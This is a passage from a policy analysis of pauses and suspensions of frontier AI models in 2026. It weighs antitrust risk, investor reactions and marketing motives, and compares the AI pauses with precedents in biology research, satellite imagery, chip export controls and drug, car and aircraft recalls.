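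The features that would make a joint pause work also create antitrust risk. Developers will only stop if they can check that the others have stopped and punish those that haven't, but a prosecutor would use written commitments, inspections and penalties to prove an agreement. A shared auditor reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because one company's failed test still stops another company's product. A developer that pauses alone runs little antitrust risk, but Felstead thinks it also achieves little. That seems right for a pause meant to slow the whole field, though less so for a pause to repair one faulty model, which can succeed whatever other developers do.

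Maxwell and colleagues favour antitrust rules that let an industry coordinate voluntary pollution cuts, because in their model companies can prevent regulation in more cases if they act together. But regulators have more reason to suspect AI developers that agree to sell less, since withholding a product can raise its price, while cutting pollution normally raises a company's costs.

A law requiring pauses would solve most of the problem, because companies that obey a law aren't conspiring. Without one, officials can do some of the coordinating by asking each company separately, as they now do in reviews before launch. Anthropic went further in June, shortly before the dispute over Fable 5, and called for a way to slow or stop development at several companies at once, with each able to verify that the others had complied, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable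 pause for frontier AI*. Anthropic's pauses since then have all been unilateral.

### How well the rule fits 2026

OpenAI said it limited the launch of GPT-5.6 because a short delay was the fastest way to a full launch, reasoning that closely follows the rule. The delay did OpenAI relatively little harm, because no customer depended on the model yet and the older models stayed on sale. OpenAI also hoped to shape the process for later releases, a benefit that a calculation about a single pause leaves out.

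Ten days before the limited launch, Fortune reported Linthicum's view that OpenAI might hesitate to release its next model for fear of losing billions to an order like the one Anthropic received. OpenAI's explanation alone is weak evidence, because a company that has agreed to something unwelcome will present it as sensible. Its decision to give up a planned open launch is more persuasive.

Anthropic's refusal on 12 June could also fit the rule. Nobody had used an export control letter against an AI model before, and on the invented figures, a company that put the chance of one below 28% would have been right to keep selling. The rule is hard to disprove because it can explain both decisions by assuming different beliefs about the government. It does make one testable prediction, that developers would become more willing to cooperate after seeing an order, and so far they have.

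The June order seems to have hurt Anthropic more by creating uncertainty than by reducing sales. FutureSearch's median forecast of the company's annual revenue rate in May 2027 stayed at $93 billion, partly because Claude Code, its fast-growing tool for programmers, ran on models that the order did not cover. But the forecast chance that Anthropic would go public by late May 2027 fell from about 88% to 78%. After Lutnick lifted the controls, FutureSearch estimated that half to three-quarters of the damage to its worst-case forecasts had disappeared. The rest remained because investors now knew the government could shut off the company's best product.

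Anthropic's prospectus lists risks from both pausing training and conflict with the government. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026) reports that pausing could delay revenue and leave the company behind its competitors. Nolan reports a warning that the Pentagon dispute might lead customers to postpone purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts. These passages show that Anthropic considers the risks real, but not how large they are. Companies have a legal incentive to mention every risk in a prospectus, and this one devotes about 94 pages to them.

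### Investors' reaction on 30 November

On 30 November, the day Amodei announced the training delay, Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% to close at $106.45. Investors may have liked the delay, but the timing alone doesn't show that it caused the rise.

Some funds had another reason to buy that day. MSCI was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at the close of trading, as Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic To Join MSCI Large Cap And FTSE Global Indexes* had reported, and funds that track those indexes had to buy the shares. According to Tech Trenches, the shares were up only about 7% in the morning. Index funds tend to buy near the close, so they may have caused the later part of the rise, but nobody can separate the two effects from the price alone. Joining an index doesn't guarantee a rise either. SpaceX's shares fell by nearly 7% on the day it joined the Nasdaq 100 in July, according to Reuters'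 *Anthropic secures Nasdaq 100 spot after volatile post-IPO ride* (2026).

The share price was also swinging for other reasons. *Anthropic-Aktie vor dem Sprung in den NASDAQ 100* (2026) gives a low of $73.85 on 25 November and a high of $123.20 on 3 December. An event study needs a record of normal price movements for comparison, and Anthropic had been listed for only eleven days.

The rise is also too large for a six-week delay to plausibly explain. Anthropic was worth roughly $1.5 trillion at its offer price of $83, so a gain of $14.57 a share added about $260 billion, nearly four years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. The delay had already been public since October. At most, the price shows that investors did not regard the announcement as a disaster.

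The reaction to the June order is no more informative. Anthropic had not yet listed its shares, and Feedbagel's *Anthropic pre-IPO shares drop 3.7% after US government orders shutdown* describes a small fall in a market where people trade on the company's value before it lists.

### Whether pauses are marketing

Tech Trenches argues that Anthropic's warnings sell its products and its shares, and cites the timing of events in 2026. In June, an essay on AI that builds itself appeared three days after Anthropic confidentially filed to go public. In September, the company released Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei asked the industry to slow down. The training delay was described as a risk to investors in the October prospectus, then as an example of safety leadership in November, once the shares were on sale. The models that earned money that quarter came out on schedule.

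The blog admits that it cannot prove anyone planned this. The dates are weak evidence because Anthropic released models and raised money so often in 2026 that almost any essay would have appeared near a release or a funding round. The change in presentation between October and November is better evidence of marketing, although a company can honestly describe a delay as both a risk and a precaution.

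Tech Trenches also compares Amodei's public proposals with a draft bill that Anthropic was privately showing to Congress in October. Under the draft, only the Commerce Department could ask a federal judge to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Amodei's November essay asks for broader powers to block models. Tech Trenches gives more weight to the private document. The draft may instead have been what Anthropic thought Congress might pass, and the essay what Amodei would prefer. Even so, anyone who read only the essay would have overestimated what the company was lobbying for.

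Amodei is open about wanting a reputation for safety. He describes a "Race to the Top", in which responsible practices attract good staff and rivals adopt the same practices to compete. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic. The strategy has had some success. Semafor's *Anthropic’s conflict with Washington complicates its IPO* observes that most of the company's fights with the White House improved its standing with the engineers it wants to hire. On this view, good publicity is an intended effect of a pause, and the decision rule should count it as a further benefit.

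A pause is a credible sign of caution only if a careless company couldn't easily do the same. Amodei writes that Anthropic has several times given up revenue or part of its lead, and in October he said that holding back Mythos had probably lost the company a large part of a lead of several months. Alongside the training delay, Anthropic also moved staff to safety work, set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, and fixed more than 18,000 security issues, according to Mathur. All of these figures and estimates come from the company, so they can only partly persuade a critic who doesn't trust it.

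The accusation of marketing is most convincing for the training delay, because outsiders can't check it and current customers lose nothing. A company that wanted good publicity while giving up little would choose something like it. The accusation is less convincing for the hold on new models that Amodei announced the same day, because Anthropic could have been selling those models.

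## Voluntary pauses in biology, satellite imagery and chip technology

Biologists, satellite companies and chip firms have also stopped work or sales while a government considered what to do, and most of these pauses have ended. All three fields involve dual-use technology. A satellite picture can help a farmer plan irrigation or an army choose a target. Biologists use the term slightly differently, for well-intentioned research that others could use to start an epidemic. Frontier models fit both meanings, since the same model can find a software flaw for an attacker or a defender, and can help with a vaccine or a pathogen.

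### Recombinant DNA

In 1971 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg put off one of his experiments. He had planned to insert DNA from a monkey virus into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus causes tumours in hamsters, and colleagues worried about what would happen if the bacterium escaped. Within two years, other researchers had made it much easier to join DNA from different organisms, so Berg's restraint alone no longer achieved much.

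In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science*, "Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules", on behalf of a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences. They asked researchers everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment until scientists understood the hazards better or had ways to contain them. One kind gave bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, and the other joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself inside a cell. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, to set up an advisory committee, and called for an international meeting.

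That meeting, held at Asilomar in California from 24 to 27 February 1975, ended the pause. The participants, about 150 people and mostly scientists, sorted experiments by estimated risk and matched each class to a level of containment, which included using weakened bacteria that could not survive outside a laboratory. Most work could resume on those terms, but the participants advised against a few experiments, such as copying DNA from the most dangerous pathogens. In June 1976 the NIH issued stricter guidelines, which bound the researchers it funded. It relaxed them from 1979, as the feared hazards failed to appear.

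The scientists set the condition for restarting and decided when they had met it. The government turned their conclusions into rules more than a year later. Berg wrote in 2008 that this would be hard to repeat. In the 1970s nearly everyone in the field worked at a public institution and could speak freely, whereas many of their successors worked for companies with products to sell. Frontier AI developers are also companies with products to sell.

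### Bird flu and gain-of-function research

In 2011 two laboratories, Ron Fouchier's in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin, made versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely passed from one person to another. In December a US advisory board on biosecurity recommended that journals publish the work without the details needed to repeat it.

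On 20 January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other flu researchers announced that they would stop such experiments for 60 days to give governments and others time to discuss them. They set no condition for restarting. In February, a meeting at the World Health Organization recommended extending the pause, and the main questions were still unresolved when the 60 days ended.

Forty researchers declared the pause over on 23 January 2013, a year and three days after it began, but only for laboratories in countries that had decided on the safety conditions for the work. The United States had not, so researchers with American funding had to wait until the US health department published its funding criteria in February. In practice, this let each government decide when a pause started by scientists would end.

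The pause did not keep the existing results secret. The advisory board changed its mind in March 2012, and both papers appeared that spring and summer. The Dutch government required Fouchier to get an export licence before sending his manuscript to *Science*, and granted it in April. It thus treated a scientific paper as an export fourteen years before Lutnick applied export controls to a hosted model. After publication, the methods were as hard to recall as an open-weight model.

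In October 2014 the White House paused new federal funding for "gain-of-function" research that could make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or easier to spread among mammals. US government laboratories had mishandled anthrax that summer and found forgotten vials of smallpox. Officials also asked researchers already doing such work to stop voluntarily, however it was funded. According to Francis Collins, then director of the NIH, the pause halted 21 projects, and the agency later made exceptions for ten of them.

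The White House science office did not set a clear condition for restarting until January 2017, more than two years into the pause, when it told funding agencies that they could resume once they had a suitable process for reviewing risky proposals. The health department adopted one eleven months later, on 19 December 2017, and the NIH lifted the pause that day.

All three biology pauses resemble a training pause more than a suspension of a hosted model, because they stopped new work but left existing knowledge in circulation. A paused laboratory can fall behind a rival, and perhaps lose a discovery to it, but no customer's software stops working. A year's delay is therefore easier for a laboratory to bear than for a company whose users can switch to a competitor the same day.

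### The power to withhold satellite pictures

Satellite companies have customers who notice when a product disappears, so their pauses are more like those of AI developers. CJR's *Blind Spots* (2026) explains that every American operator of a commercial imaging satellite has needed a government licence since 1992. Under a licence provision known as shutter control, the government can order a company to withhold images for national security. Such an order goes to the satellite company rather than a newspaper, so it largely avoids the constitutional protection of the press.

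Under the licensing rules, which CustomsMobile reproduces, the commerce secretary can issue these orders only to "Tier 2" licensees, and only after the defence or state secretary has decided that they are needed. Tier 2 covers systems with capabilities that only American satellites have. Breaking Defense counted six such licences, against 61 in Tier 1, where foreign companies already offer the same capabilities and American ones can sell almost without restriction. The tiers imply that restricting an American company achieves little if customers can buy the same image elsewhere. The US export control on Fable 5 included no test of whether foreign rivals had the same capabilities, although in Anthropic's comparison a Chinese model had found the same flaws.

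No administration has ever formally used shutter control. The Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Remote Sensing by Satellite* predicted years ago that its use would probably face a court challenge. Officials have found other ways to get the same result. In October 2001, at the start of the war in Afghanistan, the Pentagon bought all the available time on the only commercial satellite that could photograph the country in high resolution, so no one else could get those pictures.

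A buyer can also write the restriction into a contract in advance. The National Reconnaissance Office, which buys commercial satellite images for US intelligence, has included such a clause. Doug Loverro, a former head of space policy at the Pentagon, told Breaking Defense that the clause was shutter control "by another means", though consistent with earlier practice.

### Maxar and Ukraine

In March 2025, the American company Maxar reportedly cut off Ukraine's access to its satellite images. Ukrainian forces lost access on 6 March, according to a military source quoted by Seyler (2025), just after the Trump administration paused intelligence sharing with the country.

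Maxar said in a statement carried by Arab News that the US government, not the company, had decided to suspend the Ukrainian accounts. Ukraine had been using a government portal, run by Maxar as a contractor, that shares pictures the government has already bought. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that American companies were still free to photograph Ukraine and that the Ukrainian government could still buy pictures from them directly.

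Access was back by 12 March, the day after American and Ukrainian officials held talks in Jeddah, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Maxar reportedly restores Ukraine's access to high-resolution satellite imagery*. The interruption had lasted about six days and ended for diplomatic reasons. Washington controlled the accounts, so it could suspend access without any power over Maxar. An ally that uses an AI model through an American government contract could lose access in the same way, even if the developer wanted to keep serving that ally.

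### Planet Labs and the war with Iran

Planet Labs, a San Francisco company with more than 200 satellites, photographs most of the Earth's land every day. On 6 March 2026, a week into the American and Israeli air campaign against Iran, it began delaying the release of new pictures of the Gulf states and Iraq by four days. Five days later it extended the delay to two weeks and added all of Iran. It wanted to keep Iran from using the pictures to choose targets. The Spokesman-Review's *Satellite companies restrict access to Middle East imagery amid Iran war* quotes a spokesperson who called the change "Planet's decision" and denied that any government had required it.

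Planet first suspended access to pictures of the region on its own initiative. On 4 April it told customers that it would indefinitely withhold pictures taken since early March, because the US government had asked all satellite companies to do so voluntarily. According to Shakil (2026), Planet expected the suspension to last until the conflict ended and would release some pictures case by case in the meantime.

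Vantor, Maxar's renamed imaging business, said it had received no request. It had already limited access under its own policy, so officials may have seen no need to ask. Or the two companies may be describing similar conversations in different words, as Meta and its Irish regulator did in 2024.

There was a good security case for a delay. An image of troop positions helps an attacker for a few days at most, while historians and courts can still use it years later. But Sam Lair of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies told CJR that two weeks would have solved the targeting problem, and he doubted that an indefinite hold was needed. He suspected that the images had embarrassed officials. In the first days of the war, journalists had used them to show damage to American bases and a strike, probably American, that killed 175 people at a school.

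Nobody has proved that motive, and officials had reason to worry about their troops. But the government had a stake in what the public saw, which made it a poor judge of how long the hold should last. This concern is weaker for AI, because a frontier model mostly doesn't contain evidence about the officials reviewing it. Lutnick's department had no embarrassing images to withhold in June, though the administration had an old dispute with Anthropic.

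Iran could still get satellite pictures during the hold. It had its own, and in May the United States sanctioned three Chinese companies for supplying it with more. Kevin O'Connell, a former head of the US Office of Space Commerce, said that foreign competitors, including Chinese ones, soon offered pictures of the places American companies had stopped showing, according to Militarnyi's *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery* (2026). Journalists bought pictures from Airbus or used free, less detailed ones from the EU's Copernicus satellites. Washington Post reporters also used pictures that Iran had released, checked them against Planet's older ones, and counted 217 damaged or destroyed structures at American military sites.

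The US government then tried to limit those alternatives. On 26 May it asked the EU to delay the release of Copernicus images of the Gulf, and in July the EU agreed to a 24-hour delay, according to AFP's *EU grants US request to delay release of satellite images over Gulf*. The EU later removed the decision from its official journal. Libnanews' *Satellite images* (2026) reports that the investigative group Bellingcat had found similar delays over Gaza and Israel dating from March, and that in November the European Commission confirmed restrictions without naming the places or an end date. A one-day delay does little harm to a researcher's work, but if the rule is secret, outsiders cannot check whether it is still necessary.

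Planet's original delay was four days. By early July the company had restored access to about 250,000 pictures of nearly 800 sites in Iran (Israel National News' *Satellite photos show scope of damage to Iran*). Limits remained for Israel, Lebanon, Iraq and Gaza, according to LB.ua's *BBC* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the BBC's analysis. At the end of November, access was still partial.

Planet does not seem to have lost much money from the restrictions. Planet Labs' *Planet Reports Financial Results for First Quarter of Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) shows record revenue of $94.2 million for the three months to 30 April, 42% more than a year earlier, although the restrictions covered more than half of that period. One reason is that the best customers were hardly affected. The chief executive, Will Marshall, told investors in June that "all our core customers" still had immediate access and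 that the hold was really about publication, according to Alta Grove's *Planet reports 42% increase in Q1 revenue* (2026). The arrangement is much like that of an AI developer that keeps serving trusted partners while the public waits. Planet may still lose money later, since several competitors have cited the hold as a reason to buy from them instead.

### Chips that reached Huawei

In October 2024 the research firm TechInsights took apart an AI processor made by the Chinese company Huawei and found a chip from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most of the world's advanced chips. American export controls had barred TSMC from supplying Huawei since 2020. TSMC notified the US Commerce Department and stopped shipments to Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer whose order matched the chip. Sophgo denied doing business with Huawei.

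TSMC had acted without an order, but in November the Commerce Department sent it a letter, the kind Lutnick later used against Anthropic, ordering it to stop making the most advanced AI chips for Chinese customers in general. In January 2025 the department put Sophgo on its trade blacklist and tightened the rules for every chip manufacturer. By April Reuters was reporting that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more.

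Stopping early and reporting the problem did not protect TSMC from an order or an investigation. A pause by an AI developer may not satisfy officials either, but most developers would be in a better position than TSMC. It may already have broken the law, and its pause could not undo that. Officials told the think tank CSIS that TSMC had made more than two million of the processor's main chips, all of which had gone to Huawei. A developer that finds a jailbreak has usually broken no law, and it can at least stop further use by switching off its model.

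TSMC's pause also covered only one customer, but officials worried that any Chinese designer might be buying for Huawei. Anthropic had a similar problem with Mythos when it cut off the South Korean firm that officials suspected. Cutting off one customer settles the complaint about that customer, but it can also suggest that the company does not know who its other customers are.

### Chip design software

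Engineers design chips with specialised software, and three companies sell most of it: the American firms Synopsys and Cadence, and a division of Germany's Siemens. Together they had more than 70% of the Chinese market in 2025. The Commerce Department told Cadence on 23 May that it now needed a licence to supply the software to customers in China, according to the company's disclosure to investors. Siemens heard at about the same time, and Synopsys was notified by letter on 29 May.

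The letters required licences, which in theory still allowed some sales. But Synopsys told its staff in China to stop sales and services and take no new orders while it worked out what the rule meant. It also withdrew its financial forecasts. Like Anthropic a year later, it stopped more than the order strictly required because a mistake could have been a crime. These were ordered suspensions, though each company decided how far to go.

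The department withdrew the letters on 2 July, about five weeks after sending them, after the United States and China reached a trade understanding. Under it, China would speed up its exports of rare earths, metals that many industries need. Siemens restored full access almost at once, and Synopsys expected to need three business days. Neither the software nor its customers had changed. Officials had used the software as leverage in trade talks, so the three companies could not have fixed anything to get the limits lifted sooner.

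While they waited, Chinese customers could generally keep using copies already installed on their own computers until the licence keys ran out, though without updates or technical support. Chinese companies such as Empyrean sold alternatives, but these did not cover all the steps of designing an advanced chip. The restrictions lasted five weeks, which was too short to make most customers switch but long enough to make them hesitate. In September, Synopsys blamed disappointing sales of ready-made chip designs on the restrictions, trouble at a large customer and some of its own decisions. Its shares fell by more than a third in a day.

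### How a hosted model compares

| Pause | Number of suppliers | Ease of reversal | Customers' alternatives | Government as buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird flu research, 2012–13 | A few specialised laboratories | Easy to restart, but published methods stay public | No direct customers | It funded much of the work |
| Planet's pictures, 2026 | Several American companies and many foreign ones | Easy, and held pictures keep much of their value | European, Asian and Chinese pictures | One of the largest |
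| TSMC and Sophgo, 2024 | Very few at the most advanced level | Shipments could resume, but delivered chips were gone | Less advanced Chinese factories | Mainly a source of subsidies |
| Design software, 2025 | Three main companies | Days | Installed copies and weaker Chinese tools | A minor one |
| Fable 5, 2026 | A few frontier developers | Minutes to switch off, and days to return everywhere | Other hosted models and open-weight ones | A customer Anthropic could do without |

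The number of suppliers matters because a pause by one company protects the public only if users can't get the same thing elsewhere. Design software is fairly hard to get elsewhere, which is also why it was useful in a trade dispute. Satellite pictures are available from other suppliers, as was the help Fable 5 gave with the particular tasks in Amazon's report. Users can't get an equivalent of a model that is clearly ahead of its competitors, but that lead usually lasts only months. Holding the model back is then similar to delaying a satellite picture, because the delay helps only if somebody uses the time, for example to repair the flaws the model can find.

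A hosted model is the easiest of these products to switch off and on again, which makes a short pause easy to try but also easy to prolong. The flu researchers announced 60 days and stopped for a year, and Planet's four days became months. Neither had agreed at the start what would end the pause. By contrast, OpenAI promised a wider release of GPT-5.6 within weeks and managed it in 13 days. A developer that agrees to stop for a week would be wise to get the restart condition in writing first.

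Officials have the most influence over organizations they fund or buy from. The NIH could restrict gain-of-function research by withholding grants. According to Militarnyi, the analyst Ollie Ballinger argues that satellite companies take government requests seriously because the government is their largest customer. The House Intelligence Committee has asked the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies for a new plan to regulate the satellite companies they work with, which could increase the government's influence.

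Anthropic was much less dependent on government contracts. Its revenue kept growing despite the Pentagon's penalties, and in June it was able to refuse the kind of request that Planet had accepted in April. Officials then used an export control, which is slower and more public than calling a contractor. They may need such controls less often with developers that come to rely on defence contracts.

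## Recalls of medicines, cars and aircraft

Scientists, companies and officials mostly improvised the pauses in bird flu research, satellite pictures and chip software, but regulators of medicines, cars and aircraft follow written procedures that go back decades. Drug and car companies usually decide on recalls themselves, and the regulator steps in if they don't, while for aircraft the regulator normally decides.

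### Drug recalls in the United States

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can't order a company to recall most medicines. *House Bill Seeks to Add Mandatory Drug Recall Authority to FDA’s Arsenal* (Brennan, 2017) reported that the agency confirmed this when a congresswoman introduced a bill to give it the power. Controlled substances, such as opioids, are an exception. The U.S. Code's *Notification, nondistribution, and recall of controlled substances* lets the health secretary order the recall of any that has a reasonable probability of causing serious harm or death.

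For other medicines, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Enforcement Policy* describes a recall as "a voluntary action" in which a company removes or corrects a product that breaks the law seriously enough for the FDA to take legal action. A correction can be a repair or a new label, so a recalled product may stay in the pharmacy. By analogy, adding a classifier to a model that stays online could also count as a recall.

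The FDA asks a company that starts a recall to report what is wrong, how it found out, how much of the product is in circulation and how it plans to deal with it. The company doesn't have to wait for a reply before it begins. A committee of FDA scientists then evaluates the hazard, including whether the product has already hurt anyone and which patients are at greatest risk. The FDA assigns the recall to one of three classes:

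- Class I: the product has a reasonable probability of causing serious harm or death.
- Class II: it may cause temporary or reversible harm, or has a remote chance of causing serious harm.
- Class III: it is unlikely to cause harm, as with a minor labelling error.

According to the FDA's *Drug recall information for consumers, health care professionals and industry*, a Class I recall generally extends to individual patients, a Class II recall to pharmacies and a Class III recall only to wholesalers. Patients can generally keep taking a medicine under a Class II or III recall unless the company or the FDA tells them otherwise, because stopping it can do more harm than the fault. Most drug recalls are Class II, according to the FDA's *Understanding Drug Recalls with Dr. Ileana Elder*. These include many recalls since 2018 over nitrosamines, impurities found in common drugs for blood pressure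 and diabetes.

In urgent cases, the FDA can ask a company to start a recall if it hasn't already. The agency must first determine that the product presents a risk of illness, injury or gross deception, and that the public needs protection. Its letter to the company specifies the violation, the hazard class and how the recall should run. Anthropic complained in June 2026 that it had received no such details in writing. If a drug company refuses a recall, the FDA can go to court to seize the product. The FDA also decides when a recall is over and tells the company in writing.

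The main federal drug law, U.S. Congress' *P.L. 75–717* (1938), lets the health secretary suspend a drug's approval at once if the drug presents an "imminent hazard". The secretary can't delegate this decision and must offer the company a fast hearing afterwards.

A health secretary first used the power in July 1977, against phenformin, a diabetes drug that could cause a fatal build-up of acid in the blood. The FDA had already begun the ordinary withdrawal procedure, but that could take another six to twelve months. FDA staff estimated that the drug would kill 4 to 60 patients a month. The secretary ended general sales within 90 days and kept a supply for the few patients who needed it.

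Doctors and patients sued, but Judge Corcoran refused to block the suspension in *Memorandum and Order*. He held that a hazard can be imminent without being a crisis if serious harm is substantially likely before the ordinary procedure ends. The FRONTIER Act, the bill that would let the commerce secretary suspend an AI model, also depends on the word "imminent". If a court read it as broadly as Corcoran did, the secretary's power would be broader than the word suggests.

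### Vioxx and Tysabri

On 30 September 2004 the drug company Merck withdrew Vioxx, a widely used arthritis painkiller, from sale worldwide. A trial had found more heart attacks and strokes among patients who took it for over 18 months than among those who took a placebo. The FDA's *Vioxx (rofecoxib) Questions and Answers* states that Merck made the decision to withdraw the drug independently. The company had informed the FDA three days earlier, so the agency had not yet studied the data in depth.

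Merck's chief executive, Raymond Gilmartin, believed the company could have kept selling Vioxx with a new warning, according to KFF Health News' *Merck Withdraws Arthritis Drug Vioxx From Market Over Safety Concerns*. He withdrew it because of the questions the data raised and because patients had alternatives. The drug had earned $2.5 billion in 2003, and Merck's shares fell 27% in a day.

Withdrawing Vioxx did not protect Merck from lawsuits. In 2007 the company agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle claims from patients and their families. Researchers had been reporting possible heart risks for several years before the withdrawal, and a company earns less credit for acting without an order after that much warning. An FDA advisory panel voted narrowly in 2005 that Vioxx could return to the market, but Merck never brought it back.

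Tysabri, a treatment for multiple sclerosis, returned to the market after its manufacturer withdrew it. The FDA approved the drug in November 2004, when only about 1,100 patients with the disease had taken it for a year or more. Within weeks the manufacturer, Biogen Idec, reported cases of PML, a rare brain infection that usually kills or severely disables. The company withdrew the drug in February 2005, after three trial patients had developed the infection, and the FDA halted the trials.

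Biogen Idec then re-examined the trial patients and found no further cases of PML. In March 2006 an advisory committee voted unanimously for natalizumab's return (Jones and Katz, *Progressive Multifocal Leukoencephalopathy (PML) in Natalizumab-Treated Patients*). The FDA agreed on 5 June. FDAnews (2006) called the decision "rare" and reported that officials expected more deaths.

The drug itself was no safer than before, and FDA's *Questions and Answers on Natalizumab (marketed as Tysabri)* states that doctors could not predict who would get PML and had no cure for it. The FDA therefore relied on controlling who received the drug. Doctors, infusion centres and patients all had to register, and staff had to complete a checklist before every infusion. If an answer suggested a problem, they had to stop and get the prescribing doctor's permission. If a centre didn't return a patient's checklist,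 the company normally sent no more of the drug for that patient.

Because the programme tracked every patient, doctors learned that the risk was higher after two years of treatment and among people who had taken other drugs that weaken the immune system. But Jones and Katz end their slides by asking, "Does it really help?" Registration had produced better data and warnings, but showing that it had prevented infections was harder.

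Mythos 5 came back in a similar way in June 2026, when a list of named organisations regained access. Such a list could also help researchers learn how people misuse a model, but only if the developer and its users report what happens, as doctors who prescribed Tysabri had to.

### The duty to report a car defect

A carmaker that determines a defect affects safety must report it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) within five working days, under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Defect and Noncompliance Responsibility and Reports* (2020). The report must identify the vehicles, estimate what percentage have the defect and give a chronology of how the company reached its conclusion. The company must also notify owners and repair the car, replace it or refund the price.

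The reporting deadline starts when the company itself concludes that there is a defect, so it can delay the report by taking longer to decide. Engineers at General Motors knew for about a decade that some ignition switches could cut the engine and disable the airbags, but the company did not recall the cars until 2014. An AI developer with the same duty might be slow to decide that a jailbreak was serious.

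Manufacturers make most recall decisions before NHTSA gets involved, according to NHTSA's *Motor Vehicle Safety Defects and Recalls*. The agency collects complaints from drivers, and anyone can petition it to investigate. If it rejects a petition, it publishes its reasons. Amazon had no comparable procedure for reporting its jailbreak to the government.

An NHTSA investigation generally takes up to a year. If the agency finds a safety defect, it sends the manufacturer a recall request letter, which it can follow with an order. The manufacturer can challenge the order in federal court, where NHTSA has to prove that the defect exists and affects safety. An AI developer has a much harder time challenging an export control letter.

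### Cruise's driverless taxis

On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw the victim into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked hard but still hit the pedestrian. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact and tried to pull over, dragging the pedestrian about 20 feet.

Cruise met California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) the next day. Hull and Welch's *GM’s Cruise grounds its entire fleet of driverless vehicles* (2023) reports that the DMV later complained that Cruise had left out the video of the dragging, while Cruise insisted that it had shown everything. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars with immediate effect. California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) cites the cars' performance and misrepresentation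 by the company. It sets no end date but says that the DMV had told Cruise what steps to take to get the permits back. Cruise could keep testing with a safety driver on board.

Two days later Cruise chose to stop its driverless cars in every other city too. It had about 400 cars in San Francisco and 200 in Austin, Houston and Phoenix. The stop in California amounted to an ordered suspension. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) gives the company's reasons for stopping elsewhere as a new risk estimate, the DMV's decision and a wish to improve trust. The company then voluntarily recalled the software and promised to install an update before any car drove without a human again.

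Cruise owned all the cars, so it could stop them itself and had no customers to notify, much as a developer can switch off a hosted model. But Cruise waited more than three weeks after the crash to pause them, and by then regulators had stopped trusting the company. NHTSA later made Cruise pay $1.5 million for omitting the dragging from its crash reports, and required quarterly meetings and regular reports on operations and software updates. Driverless service never resumed, and General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024. An earlier pause might not have saved the business, but a full account on 3 October would have removed one of the DMV's grounds for the suspension.

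### The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX

Each country's aviation regulator decides which aircraft may fly in its airspace. Regulators normally follow the one that certified the design, which for Boeing is the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). In March 2019, most of them grounded the Boeing 737 MAX before the FAA did.

A 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people. A faulty sensor had caused the plane's flight control software, MCAS, to push the nose down repeatedly. The FAA told pilots how to respond and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. The agency estimated that without a fix, the worldwide fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. On 10 March 2019, a second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157 people.

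- On 11 March China grounded the aircraft, and Indonesia followed. The FAA told other regulators that it still considered the 737 MAX airworthy.
- On 12 March Singapore, Australia, Britain and the European Union closed their airspace to it. The FAA said it had no basis for a grounding.
- On 13 March Canada grounded it, after satellite data showed that the Ethiopian flight had moved much like the Indonesian one. President Trump announced an American grounding a few hours later, and the FAA issued the order.

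On 13 March, Boeing also publicly recommended suspending the whole fleet of 371 aircraft, though it still expressed full confidence in them. By then its recommendation hardly mattered. The FAA wanted data linking the two crashes before it acted, which is reasonable for most accidents. But this was a new aircraft with a known fault and a second crash within five months, so the regulators that acted on less evidence made the better decision. Officials had no comparable record of harm from Fable 5 when they ordered its suspension.

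The FAA published its proposed conditions for the Boeing 737 MAX's return to service in August 2020 and invited public comments. It lifted the grounding on 18 November, about 20 months after imposing it. Boeing had to change the MCAS flight-control software so that it compared two sensors, acted only once each time it detected a problem and could not overpower the pilot. Airlines had to install the software, reroute some wiring, test the sensors and make a test flight with each aircraft before it carried passengers. Pilots needed new simulator training. Canada and the EU ran their own reviews and allowed flights again in January 2021. Chinese airlines did not resume flights until January 2023.

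A later grounding was much shorter. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a 737 MAX 9 in flight, and the FAA grounded about 170 aircraft the next day. It approved an inspection procedure less than three weeks later, and airlines could return each aircraft to service once it passed. The fault was easier to find and fix than the one in MCAS, and the airlines knew what to check.

### The parts of a working recall system

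These procedures share five useful parts, although no industry has a perfect version of every one. Frontier AI has partial versions of some of them.

| Part | Medicines | Cars | Aircraft | Frontier models in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting duty | Serious side effects | Safety defects, within five working days | Serious failures and defects | Partial: laws cover serious incidents, but few jailbreaks |
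| Severity scale | Three recall classes | A general test of unreasonable risk | Grades from minor to catastrophic | Draft only, for hacking jailbreaks |
| Named decision-maker | The company, then the FDA or health secretary | The company, then NHTSA | The national regulator | Partial: the European Commission, or the US commerce secretary under a disputed power |
| Published test for return | Set for each case | An adequate remedy | A detailed public directive | None |
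| Appeal | Hearings and courts | A federal court | Courts | Partial: EU courts, but only narrow grounds in the US |

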